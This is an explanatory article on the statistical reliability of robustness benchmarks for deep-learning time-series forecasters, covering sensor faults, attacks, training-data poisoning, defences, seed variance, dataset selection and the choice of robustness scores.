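# Statistical reliability of robustness benchmarks for deep learning time-series forecasters

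## What a robustness benchmark for forecasters measures

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's meter readings. Neural networks now do much of this forecasting. They are trained on long archives of mostly sound data, but in service they receive live data from sensors that can drift, freeze or drop out, and someone who would profit from a wrong forecast may tamper with the data. A robustness benchmark is a fixed test of how much accuracy a forecaster loses under such conditions. It combines public datasets, a scoring rule and a set of perturbations, which are changes made to the input history for the test. Most benchmarks also compare defences, which are changes to the training, model or input processing meant to reduce the loss of accuracy. Researchers use the scores to rank the defences,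 and engineers use the rankings to choose one.

### Windows, horizons and errors

A forecaster takes a window of past values and predicts the next values of one or more series, or channels. The number of future steps it predicts is the horizon. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, in which all models receive 96 hours of history. The models predict the next 6 hours on two datasets and the next 96 on two others. Sliding the window forward one hour at a time turns a single recording into thousands of examples. ETTh1, a public dataset from an electricity transformer, has 17,420 hourly readings of seven channels, which makes 17,420 − 96 − 96 + 1 = 17,229 pairs of history and future. Neighbouring pairs share 95 of their 96 input hours, so together the pairs carry far less information than 17,229 independent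 examples would.

The split into training, validation and test data has to be chronological. In SensorFault-Bench, the model trains on the earliest 60% of each recording, the next 20% (validation) is used to choose settings and when to stop training, and the last 20% is the test set. Shuffling the windows before splitting would put near-copies of the test windows in the training set.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose a forecaster reads four hourly loads from a substation, in megawatts, and predicts the next three. The true history is 40, 44, 48, 52. In the perturbed version, the sensor freezes after the third hour, so the forecaster reads 40, 44, 48, 48.

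| Hours ahead | True load | Forecast from clean input | Error | Forecast from perturbed input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56 | +1 | 53 | −2 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 57 | −3 |
| 3 | 63 | 64 | +1 | 62 | −1 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, which gives 0.67 on the clean input and 2 on the perturbed one. Mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares, which gives (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 on the clean input and (4 + 9 + 1)/3 = 4.67 on the perturbed one. The degradation ratio, perturbed error divided by clean error, is 3 in MAE and 7 in MSE. The MSE ratio is larger because squaring gives the three-megawatt miss nine times the weight of a one-megawatt miss.

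The benchmark scores both forecasts against the same true future values. If it used the frozen sensor's later readings as the target, a forecaster could score well by predicting the fault. Windmann and colleagues therefore keep the targets fixed, so that any change in error comes from the injected fault.

### Faults, attacks and poisoned data

SensorFault-Bench simulates eight kinds of measurement fault. Four alter the recorded values (a constant offset, a shrunken signal, added noise, a single spike), two stretch or compress the time axis, and two remove information by freezing some channels or blanking all of them for a while. A severity between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. Neither the faults nor their severities depend on the forecaster, so the benchmark tests every model on the same kinds of fault at the same strengths.

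An attack differs in that an adversary chooses the perturbation to do harm. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, define a test-time attack as a search, among all input changes within a set budget, for the one that brings the forecast closest to a chosen false value. The attacker doesn't have to alter the series whose forecast is the target. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked the forecast for one of ten electricity series by altering the histories of others. Altering one other series raised the forecast loss by about 20%, and altering five doubled it. Because the search is run against a particular model, two defences tested under the same rules and budget usually face different perturbations. Windmann and colleagues leave attacks out of their scored tests for this reason.

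Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. A backdoor attack inserts a trigger pattern into part of the training series, followed by the pattern the attacker wants the model to forecast. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. *BACKTIME* (2024) introduced this attack to multichannel forecasting at a horizon of 12 steps, and *BadTime* (2025) extended the horizon to 720. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) poison only 3% of the time steps in 30% of the channels.

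Backdoor studies score triggered inputs in a way that can mislead readers used to fault studies, where a lower error is better. A low error on triggered inputs means that the forecast followed the attacker's pattern, so a good defence raises that error. On the traffic dataset PEMS03, the undefended models of Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the attacker's pattern more accurately (MAE of 14.2 on triggered inputs) than they forecast real traffic (MAE of 17.6 on clean inputs).

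### The main kinds of defence

In adversarial training, a search finds a perturbation that raises the model's loss on the current training examples, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights so that the model forecasts well despite the perturbation. Liu and colleagues' version, which they call a mini-max defence, trains a perturbation generator alongside the forecaster, updating each in response to the other.

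Training with random noise adds noise to the training histories without searching for harmful perturbations. Yoon and colleagues found that it usually beat ordinary training under attack and, unexpectedly, tended to improve forecasts on clean data too. Fault augmentation is a similar method that trains on simulated faults. Windmann and colleagues draw these from seven fault types, none of which is among the eight they use for scoring.

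Randomized smoothing works at prediction time, without changing the trained model. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh noise to each, and averages the resulting forecasts. Liu and colleagues prove that a perturbation can shift the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast by at most √*d*/σ times the perturbation's size, where *d* is the number of series and σ is the noise level. More noise therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but it also obscures more of the input. Papers differ in what they call smoothing. Yoon and colleagues test it with and without noise in training, whereas Liu and colleagues apply it only to models already trained with noise.

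An ensemble takes the mean or median of forecasts from several separately trained models. Their individual mistakes partly cancel, even when the models differ only in their random starting point.

Input normalization rescales each window by its own statistics. The common method is Reversible Instance Normalization (RevIN), which subtracts each channel's mean over the window, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast. This suits a series whose level actually changes, but if a faulty sensor only makes the level appear to change, reversing the steps can carry the fault into the forecast. This may be why Windmann and colleagues found that RevIN increased average degradation on all four of their datasets.

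Filters for poisoned data score each training window for signs of tampering and drop the suspicious ones. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three such filters from classification and found that they helped very little, probably because the attacker had altered only some channels and the clean channels dominated each window's score. Their method, TimeGuard, accepts or rejects data channel by channel.

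### Why one training run is a single draw

The training seed is the number that starts the random number generator used to train a neural network. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and often other choices too. SensorFault-Bench, for example, derives separate seeds for data, model and evaluation from one master seed. These determine which 10,000 windows the model trains on, which settings the tuning tries, and which test windows and fault draws enter the score. Two papers that both repeat an experiment with three seeds may therefore have varied different parts of it. *TinyCast* (2026) points out that repeating a run with the same seed can still give results that differ in the last bits, because graphics-card software may choose different routines and add numbers in a different order.

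A method's score depends on the random seed, so a single run is one draw from a distribution of possible scores. In *GNA* (2026), the error of an ordinary forecaster varied between seeds by a median of 4% across twelve datasets, and by up to 20% on traffic data. If a defence beats its baseline by 3%, with one run of each, that is very weak evidence that the defence is better.

Suppose five runs of one defence give perturbed MSEs of 0.50, 0.46, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.57. The mean is 0.51. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far single runs typically lie from that mean. The squared deviations add up to 0.0070; dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives 0.042. The standard error (SE) describes the uncertainty of the mean and is 0.042/√5 = 0.019. More runs will shrink the SE but not the SD, which reflects how much the method's results vary between runs.

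A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the SE. With five runs the multiple is 2.78, from Student's *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the interval goes from 0.46 to 0.56. If the runs are independent and their scores roughly normal, about 95% of intervals computed this way, each from five new seeds, would contain the mean over all seeds.

In a results table, "±" can stand for any of these quantities. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports an MSE of 0.468 ± 0.013 over five seeds for its forecaster on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 steps, and states that 0.013 is the SD. The SE is therefore 0.006, and the 95% interval is about 0.45 to 0.48. A reader who mistook 0.013 for the SE would calculate an interval more than twice as wide. At a horizon of 192 steps, the SD on the same dataset is only 0.001, so the spread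 in one setting poorly predicts the spread in another.

An interval also reflects only the variation included in its calculation. The intervals in *TinyCast* come from resampling the test configurations, and nearly all its comparisons between variants use one training run per variant, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would change with retraining.

### What "A is more robust than B" takes for granted

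When defence A scores better than defence B in a benchmark, the result was observed with certain seeds, recordings, architectures, perturbations and amounts of tuning, and on the last stretch of each recording. Most readers conclude that A is more robust than B, which generalizes over all six conditions. In the table below, the case on perturbations comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Windmann and colleagues or from the dimensions of their data.

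| The claim generalizes over | What a benchmark usually has | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | One run, or a few | Fault augmentation reduced degradation on wind-turbine data with some seeds and increased it with others |
| Test periods | The end of each recording | The last 20% of ETTh1 is about 145 days |
| Datasets | A handful | Adversarial training reduced degradation on air-quality and wind-turbine data and increased it on road traffic |
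| Architectures | A handful | On road traffic, adversarial training changed the degradation ratio by −0.03 in one architecture (ModernTCN) and +0.08 in another (TSMixer), in the same set of runs |
| Perturbations | A fixed list, or one attack | On road traffic, smoothing had a lower loss than mini-max training when the attack could alter one series (0.153 against 0.170) and a much higher one when it could alter nine (0.424 against 0.197) |
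| Tuning | One search procedure | Selecting settings by error on perturbed instead of clean validation data changed the winner in 18 of 28 searches |

Extra seeds help with the first row only, because even a hundred runs on ETTh1 are all tested on the same 145 days. Extra test windows are also of limited help. SensorFault-Bench draws 10,000 per dataset, but ETTh1 has fewer than 3,500 distinct test windows, and these overlap heavily.

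A wrong ranking can lead someone to choose a forecaster whose defence fails in use. A grid operator, for example, schedules generation and reserves using forecasts of demand and wind power. If the defence fails when a data feed freezes, the control room has to deal with a bad forecast and a faulty sensor at the same time. Such faults are routine in large sensor networks. Defences also have drawbacks even when they work. Adversarial training makes every retraining longer, smoothing multiplies the computation behind each forecast, and a defence that increases error on clean data does so every day, whether or not a fault occurs. An operator misled by a ranking accepts these drawbacks for protection that a less demanding method might have given. Even a sound ranking is only a screening step, and Windmann and colleagues advise testing a model against recorded faults from the system in question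 before relying on it there.

Operators also install a single trained model, whereas rankings usually compare averages. Windmann and colleagues trained and tuned the forecaster PatchTST three times on air-quality data from Beijing, changing only the seed. Its MSE on clean data was 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330. Under the most damaging of the eight faults, its MSE was 0.465, 1.154 and 0.445. An operator could not have predicted the second model's much larger error from its clean MSE.

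## Choosing datasets, models and perturbations

### What the public datasets contain

Most forecasting benchmarks use the same few public recordings. The last column of the table shows how much time the test data cover if they are the final 20% of each recording, as in SensorFault-Bench.

| Dataset | Contents | Channels | Interval | Time covered | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 each | 1 hour | 2 years | 145 days |
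| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same | 7 each | 15 minutes | 2 years | 145 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour | 3 years | 219 days |
| Weather | Meteorological readings | 21 | 10 minutes | 1 year | 73 days |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 2 years | 146 days |
| PEMS03, 04, 07, 08 | Traffic flow on Californian freeways | 170 to 883 | 5 minutes | 2 to 3 months | 12 to 20 days |

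These recordings are free and regular, and a new result on them is easy to compare with older ones. But the Weather test period is shorter than a full season, and the PEMS test periods last only two or three weeks. Training time also limits the choice. Traffic took 512 of the 624 GPU-hours that Windmann and colleagues used to train for one seed.

The four ETT sets come from only two transformers, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Robustness* that the hourly file ETTh1 is an aggregated version of the 15-minute file ETTm1. ETTh2 and ETTm2 are a similar pair from the second transformer. A forecaster that is robust on one file of a pair will probably be robust on the other, because both cover the same transformer over the same two years.

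Counting related files as separate datasets can change a ranking. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages each forecaster's degradation ratio over six datasets, four of which are ETT files, two from each of two electrical transformers. N-BEATS, a network of fully connected layers, has a mean ratio of 54.6, and Autoformer, an attention-based network, has 48.0, so Autoformer looks more robust. Averaging the two files from each electrical transformer first, so that each physical source counts once, gives 52.6 for N-BEATS and 58.0 for Autoformer, which reverses the order. Neither order is very reliable, because Autoformer's ratio is 168 on Electricity and below 34 on every other dataset.

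Building a new dataset from a larger archive avoids some of these problems, but it takes care. Windmann and colleagues built two this way, one from Beijing air-quality data (12 channels) and one from a wind turbine at Penmanshiel in Scotland (65 channels). They screened every station and turbine for gaps using the same rules, then chose one station and one turbine before training any model, so the results could not influence the choice. They also removed turbine channels, such as running totals, that might reveal the target. The pollution readings still had gaps of up to 24 hours, which they filled with the last valid value. As a result, 1.34% of the "true" values in the Beijing test windows are repeated readings like those from a frozen sensor.

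Robustness results depend on the forecasting task as well as the dataset. On ETTh1, Windmann and colleagues compared forecasting all seven channels with forecasting oil temperature alone, using the same inputs. At a horizon of 96 hours, the most damaging fault for all seven models was a frozen or missing signal when they forecast every channel, but noise or a shrunken signal when they forecast only oil temperature. Benchmark designers therefore have to fix the targets and horizons, along with the datasets, before anyone sees results.

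### How selecting datasets can make a model look best

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an author can improve a method's ranking by choosing the datasets. The study ran seven classical and six neural forecasting methods on a pool of public datasets (thirteen according to the text, fourteen according to the table). It ranked the methods by a percentage error on subsets of the pool, then looked for the subsets on which each method ranked best. With thirteen datasets, such a search can choose among 715 different groups of four.

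| Datasets reported | Methods that could appear best | Methods that could appear in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 6 | | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. The neural forecasters Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset. Even so, an author could have presented Informer as the best method by selecting five datasets, or TCN by selecting six.

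These figures are upper limits, because they come from a search for the most flattering subset and don't measure how often authors search for one. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" both for deliberate selection and for cases where an honest author ends up with a flattering subset by chance. They also measured only accuracy on clean data. A robustness benchmark probably leaves more room for cherry-picking, because its author also chooses the faults, their strength and the architectures to which the defences are applied. Extra datasets help only if they come from new sources, so going from three datasets to six by adding ETT files would not give the full reduction in risk.

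The remedy is to list the datasets and the reason for choosing each before the first run, then report the results for every dataset separately. The list should include each dataset's version, because different datasets can share a name. The Traffic dataset used by Roque and colleagues has 207 daily series, whereas the one in SensorFault-Bench has 862 hourly series.

### Foundation models and contaminated test data

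A foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on a large, mixed collection of series and then applied to new data without further training. The public datasets have been online for years, and Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) think it likely that parts of them have entered pretraining collections. A foundation model's low error may therefore mean that it has memorized the test data, a problem that models trained from scratch do not have.

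Zhao and colleagues argue that memorization affects a fault benchmark less, because the benchmark generates faults at evaluation time and a memorized clean sequence does not contain them. But the faults change only the input. The targets are still the original future values, and a model that recognizes the series from the undamaged part of its history might recall them and so look robust. Memorization could also make a model look less robust. If recall works on clean inputs but fails on perturbed ones, the clean error is artificially low, which raises the degradation ratio. In TS-Fault, the three foundation models had the largest ratios of the 21 forecasters. They also had the largest absolute increases in error, so a low clean error can't be the whole explanation.

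The best protection against pretraining contamination is data recorded after the model's release. Qiao and colleagues come close to this with TIME, a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They also move the test window forward by a full horizon each time, so the targets don't overlap. However, pretraining collections may still contain some of these datasets, and the protection weakens once the data are public. Qiao and colleagues also count the same data at two sampling frequencies as two datasets, so the 50 datasets may come from fewer than 50 sources. If a benchmark has to test foundation models on older datasets, it should at least report their results separately from those of models trained from scratch.

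### Which models to include

A defence can help one architecture and harm another, so the models tested should have different architectures. Windmann and colleagues train five: a linear model (DLinear), a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (ModernTCN), a network of simple fully connected layers (TSMixer) and an attention-based model (PatchTST). They add the foundation model Chronos-2 and a naive forecaster that repeats either the last value or the last day. The naive forecaster takes almost no compute and shows whether a more complicated model improves forecasts on a given dataset. On clean Beijing data Chronos-2 only matched the naive forecaster, and on the wind-turbine data it did worse.

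Each defence then needs an undefended baseline of the same architecture. That rules out the naive forecaster, which has nothing to train, and Chronos-2, which the benchmark uses as released. It also rules out testing RevIN on PatchTST, because PatchTST already normalizes each window this way. With seven defences and the five remaining architectures, that leaves 34 pairs per dataset.

### Random sensor faults

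SensorFault-Bench grew out of the 2025 benchmark by Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, which tested nine architectures on six industrial datasets, including ETTh1 and ETTm1. The earlier benchmark applied ten disturbances to 10% of the sensors and raised the severity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It compared architectures but did not test defences. Most disturbances left the target unchanged, but the missing-data disturbance shifted the forecast window, so the clean and perturbed errors were measured over different periods.

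In the 2026 version, Windmann and colleagues keep the target fixed throughout and test each fault as follows.

1. They rescale every channel by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, so that a fault of a given strength means the same thing on every channel.
2. They draw 10,000 test windows at random and record each model's clean error on them.
3. For each window and each fault, they draw a severity uniformly between 0 and 1. Except for missing data, the severity also determines how many channels the fault affects.
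4. They draw the affected channels and, where the fault has a position in time, its position. Then they alter the history and score the new forecast against the unaltered future.

The table shows what severity means for a history of 96 hours. Offsets, noise and spikes are measured in SDs of the channel.

| Fault | At severity 0.5 | At severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | +0.375 SD | +0.75 SD |
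| Shrunken signal | 62.5% of its size | 25% of its size |
| Added noise | Noise with an SD of 0.5 | Noise with an SD of 1 |
| Single spike | +3.75 SD | +7.5 SD |
| Time stretched, over 48 hours | 3 times slower | 5 times slower |
| Time compressed, over 48 hours | 1.8 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Frozen channels | 48 hours | 95 hours |
| All channels missing | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The number of affected channels is 1 + ⌊*s*(⌈*m*/2⌉ − 1)⌋, where *s* is the severity, *m* is the number of continuous channels, ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. For the seven channels of ETTh1, this gives 1 + ⌊3*s*⌋, which is one channel for severities below 1/3, two from 1/3 to just below 2/3, and three from 2/3 to just below 1. The nominal maximum of four is reached only at a severity of exactly 1, which a random draw practically never produces.

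A single severity scale makes the datasets comparable, but it does not describe how often faults occur or how severe they are in any real plant. Windmann and colleagues based some of the upper limits on reported faults, such as aerospace sensors that shrank signals to between 30% and 70% of their size, and set the others by judgement. They also tested how much drawing severities uniformly affects the results by giving more weight to mild faults, which lowered the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3. This changed the sign of 5 of 24 average effects for three defences. On the Beijing data, RevIN went from raising the degradation ratio under the worst fault by 0.053 to lowering it by 0.016. An effect that small is better described as undetermined than as a benefit or a harm.

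The benchmark applies faults only one at a time, although an operator may also care about how a model handles combinations. An operator may also want a forecaster that uses information about which values are missing. The benchmark can't measure the benefit of that information because it fills missing values with the last valid reading and doesn't mark them in the model's input.

### Faults placed where they do most damage

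Zhao and colleagues object that random placement may put a fault in a part of the input that the forecaster barely uses. In TS-Fault, each model forecasts the next 96 steps from the previous 336. The four fault modes are a short disturbance whose timing is also distorted, a break in the usual relation between channels, a change of regime combined with missing data, and a sensor failure that spreads to other channels.

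To place a fault, the benchmark scores candidate stretches of the history by a weighted sum of four quantities:

- how badly a simple model fitted to one half of the stretch predicts the other half, which is a sign that the series changes there
- how close the stretch lies to a peak or valley of the series' main cycle
- how much the series fluctuates within it
- how much a reference model's forecast changes when the stretch is hidden

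It then picks at random among the highest-scoring stretches and applies the fault at one of five difficulty levels. Six datasets, four modes and five levels make 120 configurations, and each has 20 pairs of clean and faulted histories. With only 20 pairs, compared with 10,000 windows per fault in SensorFault-Bench, results for a single configuration will be noisy.

Using a reference model to place faults makes the test harder than placing them at random. It is not a true attack, because the placement does not depend on the model under test. All forecasters therefore face the same faults, but those that resemble the reference model may be at a disadvantage.

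The size of the faults is harder to defend. The first two modes raised every model's median error by 18% or less, whereas the other two typically raised it by hundreds or thousands of percent. The naive forecaster, which repeats the last reading, had an MSE of 1.2 on clean data and 129.5 on average over all faults. The faults must therefore have moved that reading by roughly √128, or 11 units, in root-mean-square terms. The clean errors suggest that one unit is about one standard deviation. For comparison, the strongest constant offset in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75. Many data pipelines would use a simple range check to reject readings shifted by 11 units before they reached the forecaster. The contrast between the modes thus mixes the kind of fault with its size, and level-5 faults in different modes are not comparable.

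Another problem with the regime-change mode is that the history appears to enter a new regime while the target continues the old one, so a forecaster scores well only by ignoring the apparent change. If a power grid really had changed regime, ignoring the change would be a mistake. This mode therefore measures resistance to false alarms, which is useful, but not how well a forecaster handles real change.

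### Bounded attacks

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six foundation models on eight datasets with adversarial perturbations. Their protocol specifies the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge. The goal is either to make the forecast wrong in any way or to push it towards a chosen shape, such as a reversed trend. The budget limits both the share of time steps the attacker may change and the size of each change. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model to seeing only its forecasts. They found that small perturbations could change the forecasts substantially and in controlled ways.

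A published attack result is hard to interpret unless it states the dataset, model and perturbation. The perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the input, needs particular care. Zhang and colleagues scale this budget by the variance of the input history. If one series fluctuates twice as widely as another, its variance is four times as large, so the attacker may change it by twice as much relative to its normal fluctuations. Scaling by the standard deviation would give every series the same relative budget.

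A realistic attack also has to be consistent over time. With a history of 96 steps, a single reading appears in up to 96 overlapping windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that attacks usually treat each window separately and so may assign the same reading many different false values. This is impossible in a stored record, where each reading has one value. A benchmark presented as a test of tampering with stored data should therefore require one perturbation per time step. Otherwise, it tests forecasters against a stronger attacker than could exist in that setting. The same inconsistency is harmless in a benchmark of random faults that scores each window alone, but such a benchmark does not show how a forecaster behaves when a fault persists for days.

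### Sharing the perturbation draws

When a benchmark draws faults at random, it should test every method on the same windows, with the same fault severities, channels and positions. Otherwise one defence may score better because it received milder faults. Windmann and colleagues redrew the test windows and faults four times without retraining any model. On the Beijing data, the degradation ratio under the worst fault changed by 0.037 on average and by up to 0.106. Fault augmentation lowered that ratio by 0.039 on the same dataset, so different draws could have hidden or doubled its effect.

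Testing both methods on the same fault draws helps because each draw tends to move both scores in the same direction. Suppose each score varies with an SD of 0.04 when the faults are redrawn. If each method has its own draws, the difference between the scores has an SD of 0.04 × √2 = 0.057. If the methods share draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the SD is 0.04 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.018. Sharing draws therefore makes the comparison about three times as precise with no extra computation.

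Sharing random draws between methods doesn't remove luck completely, because the draws may still suit one method. Repeating the evaluation with a few other sets of draws takes little compute, since it needs no training. When Windmann and colleagues did this for three defences, only two effects changed sign, both close to zero. Under attack, methods can't share perturbations, but they can be tested with the same attack budget, attacker knowledge and set of windows.

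### Keeping the scored faults out of training and selection

Training a defence on the same faults used to test it doesn't show how well it handles unexpected faults, which an operator also needs to know. Windmann and colleagues therefore keep their training faults, which include gradual drifts, amplified signals, clipped signals and lost data packets, separate from those used for scoring.

However, some training faults resemble test faults that have different names. The packet-loss fault used in training repeats the last valid value for a while, as do the frozen-channel and missing-data faults in the test. Fault augmentation did best on Traffic, where frozen and missing data did the most damage, so part of its gain may come from this resemblance. Training with random noise has a similar advantage, since added noise is one of the eight scored faults. It was among the two best defences on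 the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where noise was usually the most damaging fault. A stricter benchmark would also report each defence's score without the faults that resemble its training.

Zhao and colleagues instead propose publishing the fault generator but scoring models on combinations of settings that no participant has seen. This prevents participants from tuning to exact values, though they can still train a defence on the same kinds of fault.

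Model selection can also let the test faults shape a model that never trained on them, if someone picks the settings with the lowest validation error under those faults. Windmann and colleagues therefore select on clean validation data. When they selected under the scored faults instead, some defences gained much more than others. On the wind-turbine data, the average reduction in the degradation ratio rose from 0.036 to 0.081 for noise training but only from 0.059 to 0.067 for adversarial training, which put noise training ahead.

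Selecting settings by clean error may also lead a benchmark to underrate a defence that works well at full strength. Many defences have a strength setting that raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so selecting by clean error favours the mildest setting. An operator with recordings of real faults has good reason to use them for selection. A benchmark could imitate this by selecting on the separate training faults, provided that it does so for every method, including the undefended baseline.

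### Attacks strong enough to test the defence

Attack benchmarks have a weakness that fault benchmarks do not, because they rely on a search to estimate the largest error that any perturbation within the budget could cause. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured error is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The gap between the two depends on the search and the model, and a defence can widen it by making the search harder without making the forecaster safer.

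Suppose that the true worst-case MSE is 0.50 with defence A and 0.55 with defence B. The search finds 0.48 against A but gets stuck at 0.35 against B. B then appears clearly more robust in the benchmark, although it is the worse of the two. More seeds and test windows would only make this wrong result look more certain, because the search would underestimate B's worst-case error each time.

Su and colleagues note that single-step attacks may do poorly against complex models, and that taking repeated small steps from a random starting point is more reliable. Defences that add randomness or process the input need particular attention, because an attack designed against the forecaster alone may not account for how the defence changes the forecasts.

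Some checks can show that an attack is too weak, though none can prove that it is strong enough. The error should not fall when the attacker gets a larger budget or more search steps. An attacker with full access to the model should raise the error at least as much as one who sees only the forecasts, and a deliberate perturbation should raise it more than random noise of the same size. Perturbations found against the undefended baseline should not raise the defended model's error more than those found against the defended model itself. These checks have to be run for every defence, since an attack that passes them on the baseline may still be too weak against a defended model. If the attack fails any check on a defence, that defence's score is too optimistic and should be left out of the ranking until it is recomputed with a stronger attack.

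## Choosing a robustness score

Testing a trained forecaster produces one clean error and a perturbed error for each scenario (each kind of fault or attack in the benchmark). To compare defences, a benchmark has to reduce these numbers to one or a few scores. The common scores measure different things, and the method that does best often depends on which score is used.

### The common scores

In the table, *C* is a model's clean error, *Pₖ* is its perturbed error in scenario *k*, and *K* is the number of scenarios.

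| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed error | *Pₖ* | How wrong are the forecasts during the fault? |
| Increase in error | *Pₖ* − *C* | How much error does the fault add? |
| Degradation ratio | *Rₖ* = *Pₖ*/*C* | By what factor does the fault multiply the model's usual error? |
| Mean case | (*R₁* + … + *R_K*)/*K* | How does the model do across the listed faults? |
| Worst case | largest *Rₖ* | How does it do under the fault that harms it most? |
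| Difference from baseline | defended score − undefended score | What did the defence change? |

The mean and worst case can also use perturbed errors instead of ratios. This choice doesn't change which scenario is worst for a single model, because *C* is the same in every scenario. But two models can have different worst scenarios, so a comparison of worst cases may compare one model's error on missing data with another's error on frozen channels.

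The "worst case" score in SensorFault-Bench can also understate the harm from severe faults, because Windmann and colleagues average each scenario over all severities before taking the maximum. If a fault did no harm below a severity of 0.9 and multiplied the error by six above it, the scenario's ratio would be only 1.5. Zhao and colleagues define a stricter worst case for TS-Fault, the highest expected error at any setting of the fault, but they report averages in their results tables.

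The mean across faults depends on which faults the benchmark includes. Frozen channels and missing data both replace readings with a repeated value, so a benchmark that includes both gives that kind of failure twice the weight. A mean can also hide one severe failure among several harmless faults, which is why Windmann and colleagues prefer the maximum.

### How the score decides the winner

In Windmann and colleagues' results for ETTh1, with all seven channels forecast 96 hours ahead, a different model ranks first on each of three scores.

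| Forecaster | Clean MSE | MSE under its worst fault | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **0.431** | 0.566 | 1.312 |
| DLinear | 0.438 | **0.548** | 1.251 |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 0.562 | 1.216 |
| TSMixer | 0.475 | 0.555 | 1.169 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.448 |
| Naive (repeats the last day) | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.288 |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | **1.064** |

GRU has the best ratio, but its error on clean inputs is higher than PatchTST's error under PatchTST's worst fault. PatchTST is therefore the better choice of the two for an operator, whether or not they expect a fault. A model can get a good ratio by making little use of its input. For example, a forecaster that always predicted the training mean would have a ratio of exactly 1.

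Defences raise the same problem. The adversarial training in SensorFault-Bench finds its perturbations by projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in small steps within the budget. In the main results on Traffic (seed 42), PGD training lowered the worst-scenario MSE by an average of 0.016 over five architectures but raised the degradation ratio by 0.023, because it lowered clean MSE by more, 0.020. The ratio falls only if the perturbed error falls by a larger percentage than the clean error. For example, if a baseline has a clean error of 0.60 and a perturbed error of 0.75, subtracting 0.020 from the first and 0.016 from the second improves both but raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.27.

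On Traffic, RevIN lowered clean error the most, an ensemble lowered worst-scenario error the most, and fault augmentation lowered the ratio the most. A paper that reported only one of these scores could therefore present any of the three methods as the best defence.

RevIN lowers clean error but raises perturbed error. On ETTh1 it lowered clean MSE by 0.045 and raised worst-scenario MSE by 0.010, and the ratio went up by 0.124. On Traffic the changes were −0.063, +0.071 and +0.267. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. If a fault is present for a fraction *q* of the time, the average error is (1 − *q*)*C* + *qP*, where *C* is the clean error and *P* is the perturbed error. Even if every fault were the most damaging kind, RevIN would lower the average error on ETTh1 as long as faults were present less than 82% of the time (0.045/0.055). On Traffic the limit is 47%.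 These limits assume that a given squared error matters equally whether or not a fault is present. They would be lower for an operator for whom errors during faults are more harmful.

Windmann and colleagues use the ratio as their main measure of robustness because a defence can lower the perturbed error just by making the model more accurate in general. That is a good reason when testing whether a method reduces sensitivity to faults. The source of the improvement hardly matters to someone choosing a model to install, and PGD training on Traffic improved forecasts with or without a fault.

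### Ratios with small or noisy denominators

When the clean error is small, a modest added error produces a very large ratio. Windmann and colleagues also trained DLinear to forecast only the oil temperature in ETTh1, at two horizons.

| Horizon | Clean MSE | MSE under worst fault | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.106 | 0.188 | 0.082 | 1.77 |
| 6 hours | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.094 | 6.19 |

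The fault adds almost the same error at both horizons, and the total error under a fault is lower at 6 hours. The ratio is still more than three times as large at 6 hours because the next few hours of oil temperature are easy to forecast from clean data. It is also more sensitive to small changes in the clean MSE. If the clean MSE rose by 0.001, the ratio would fall by about 0.33 at 6 hours but by less than 0.02 at 96 hours.

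Noise in the clean error passes into the ratio too. For small variations, the relative SD of the ratio is approximately

√(*p*² + *c*² − 2*rpc*),

where *p* and *c* are the relative SDs of the perturbed and clean errors and *r* is their correlation. If both errors vary by 5% and are independent, the ratio varies by 7.1%. With a correlation of 0.9, it varies by only 2.2%. A benchmark should therefore measure both errors on the same test windows, as SensorFault-Bench does, so that an unusually hard sample of windows raises them together.

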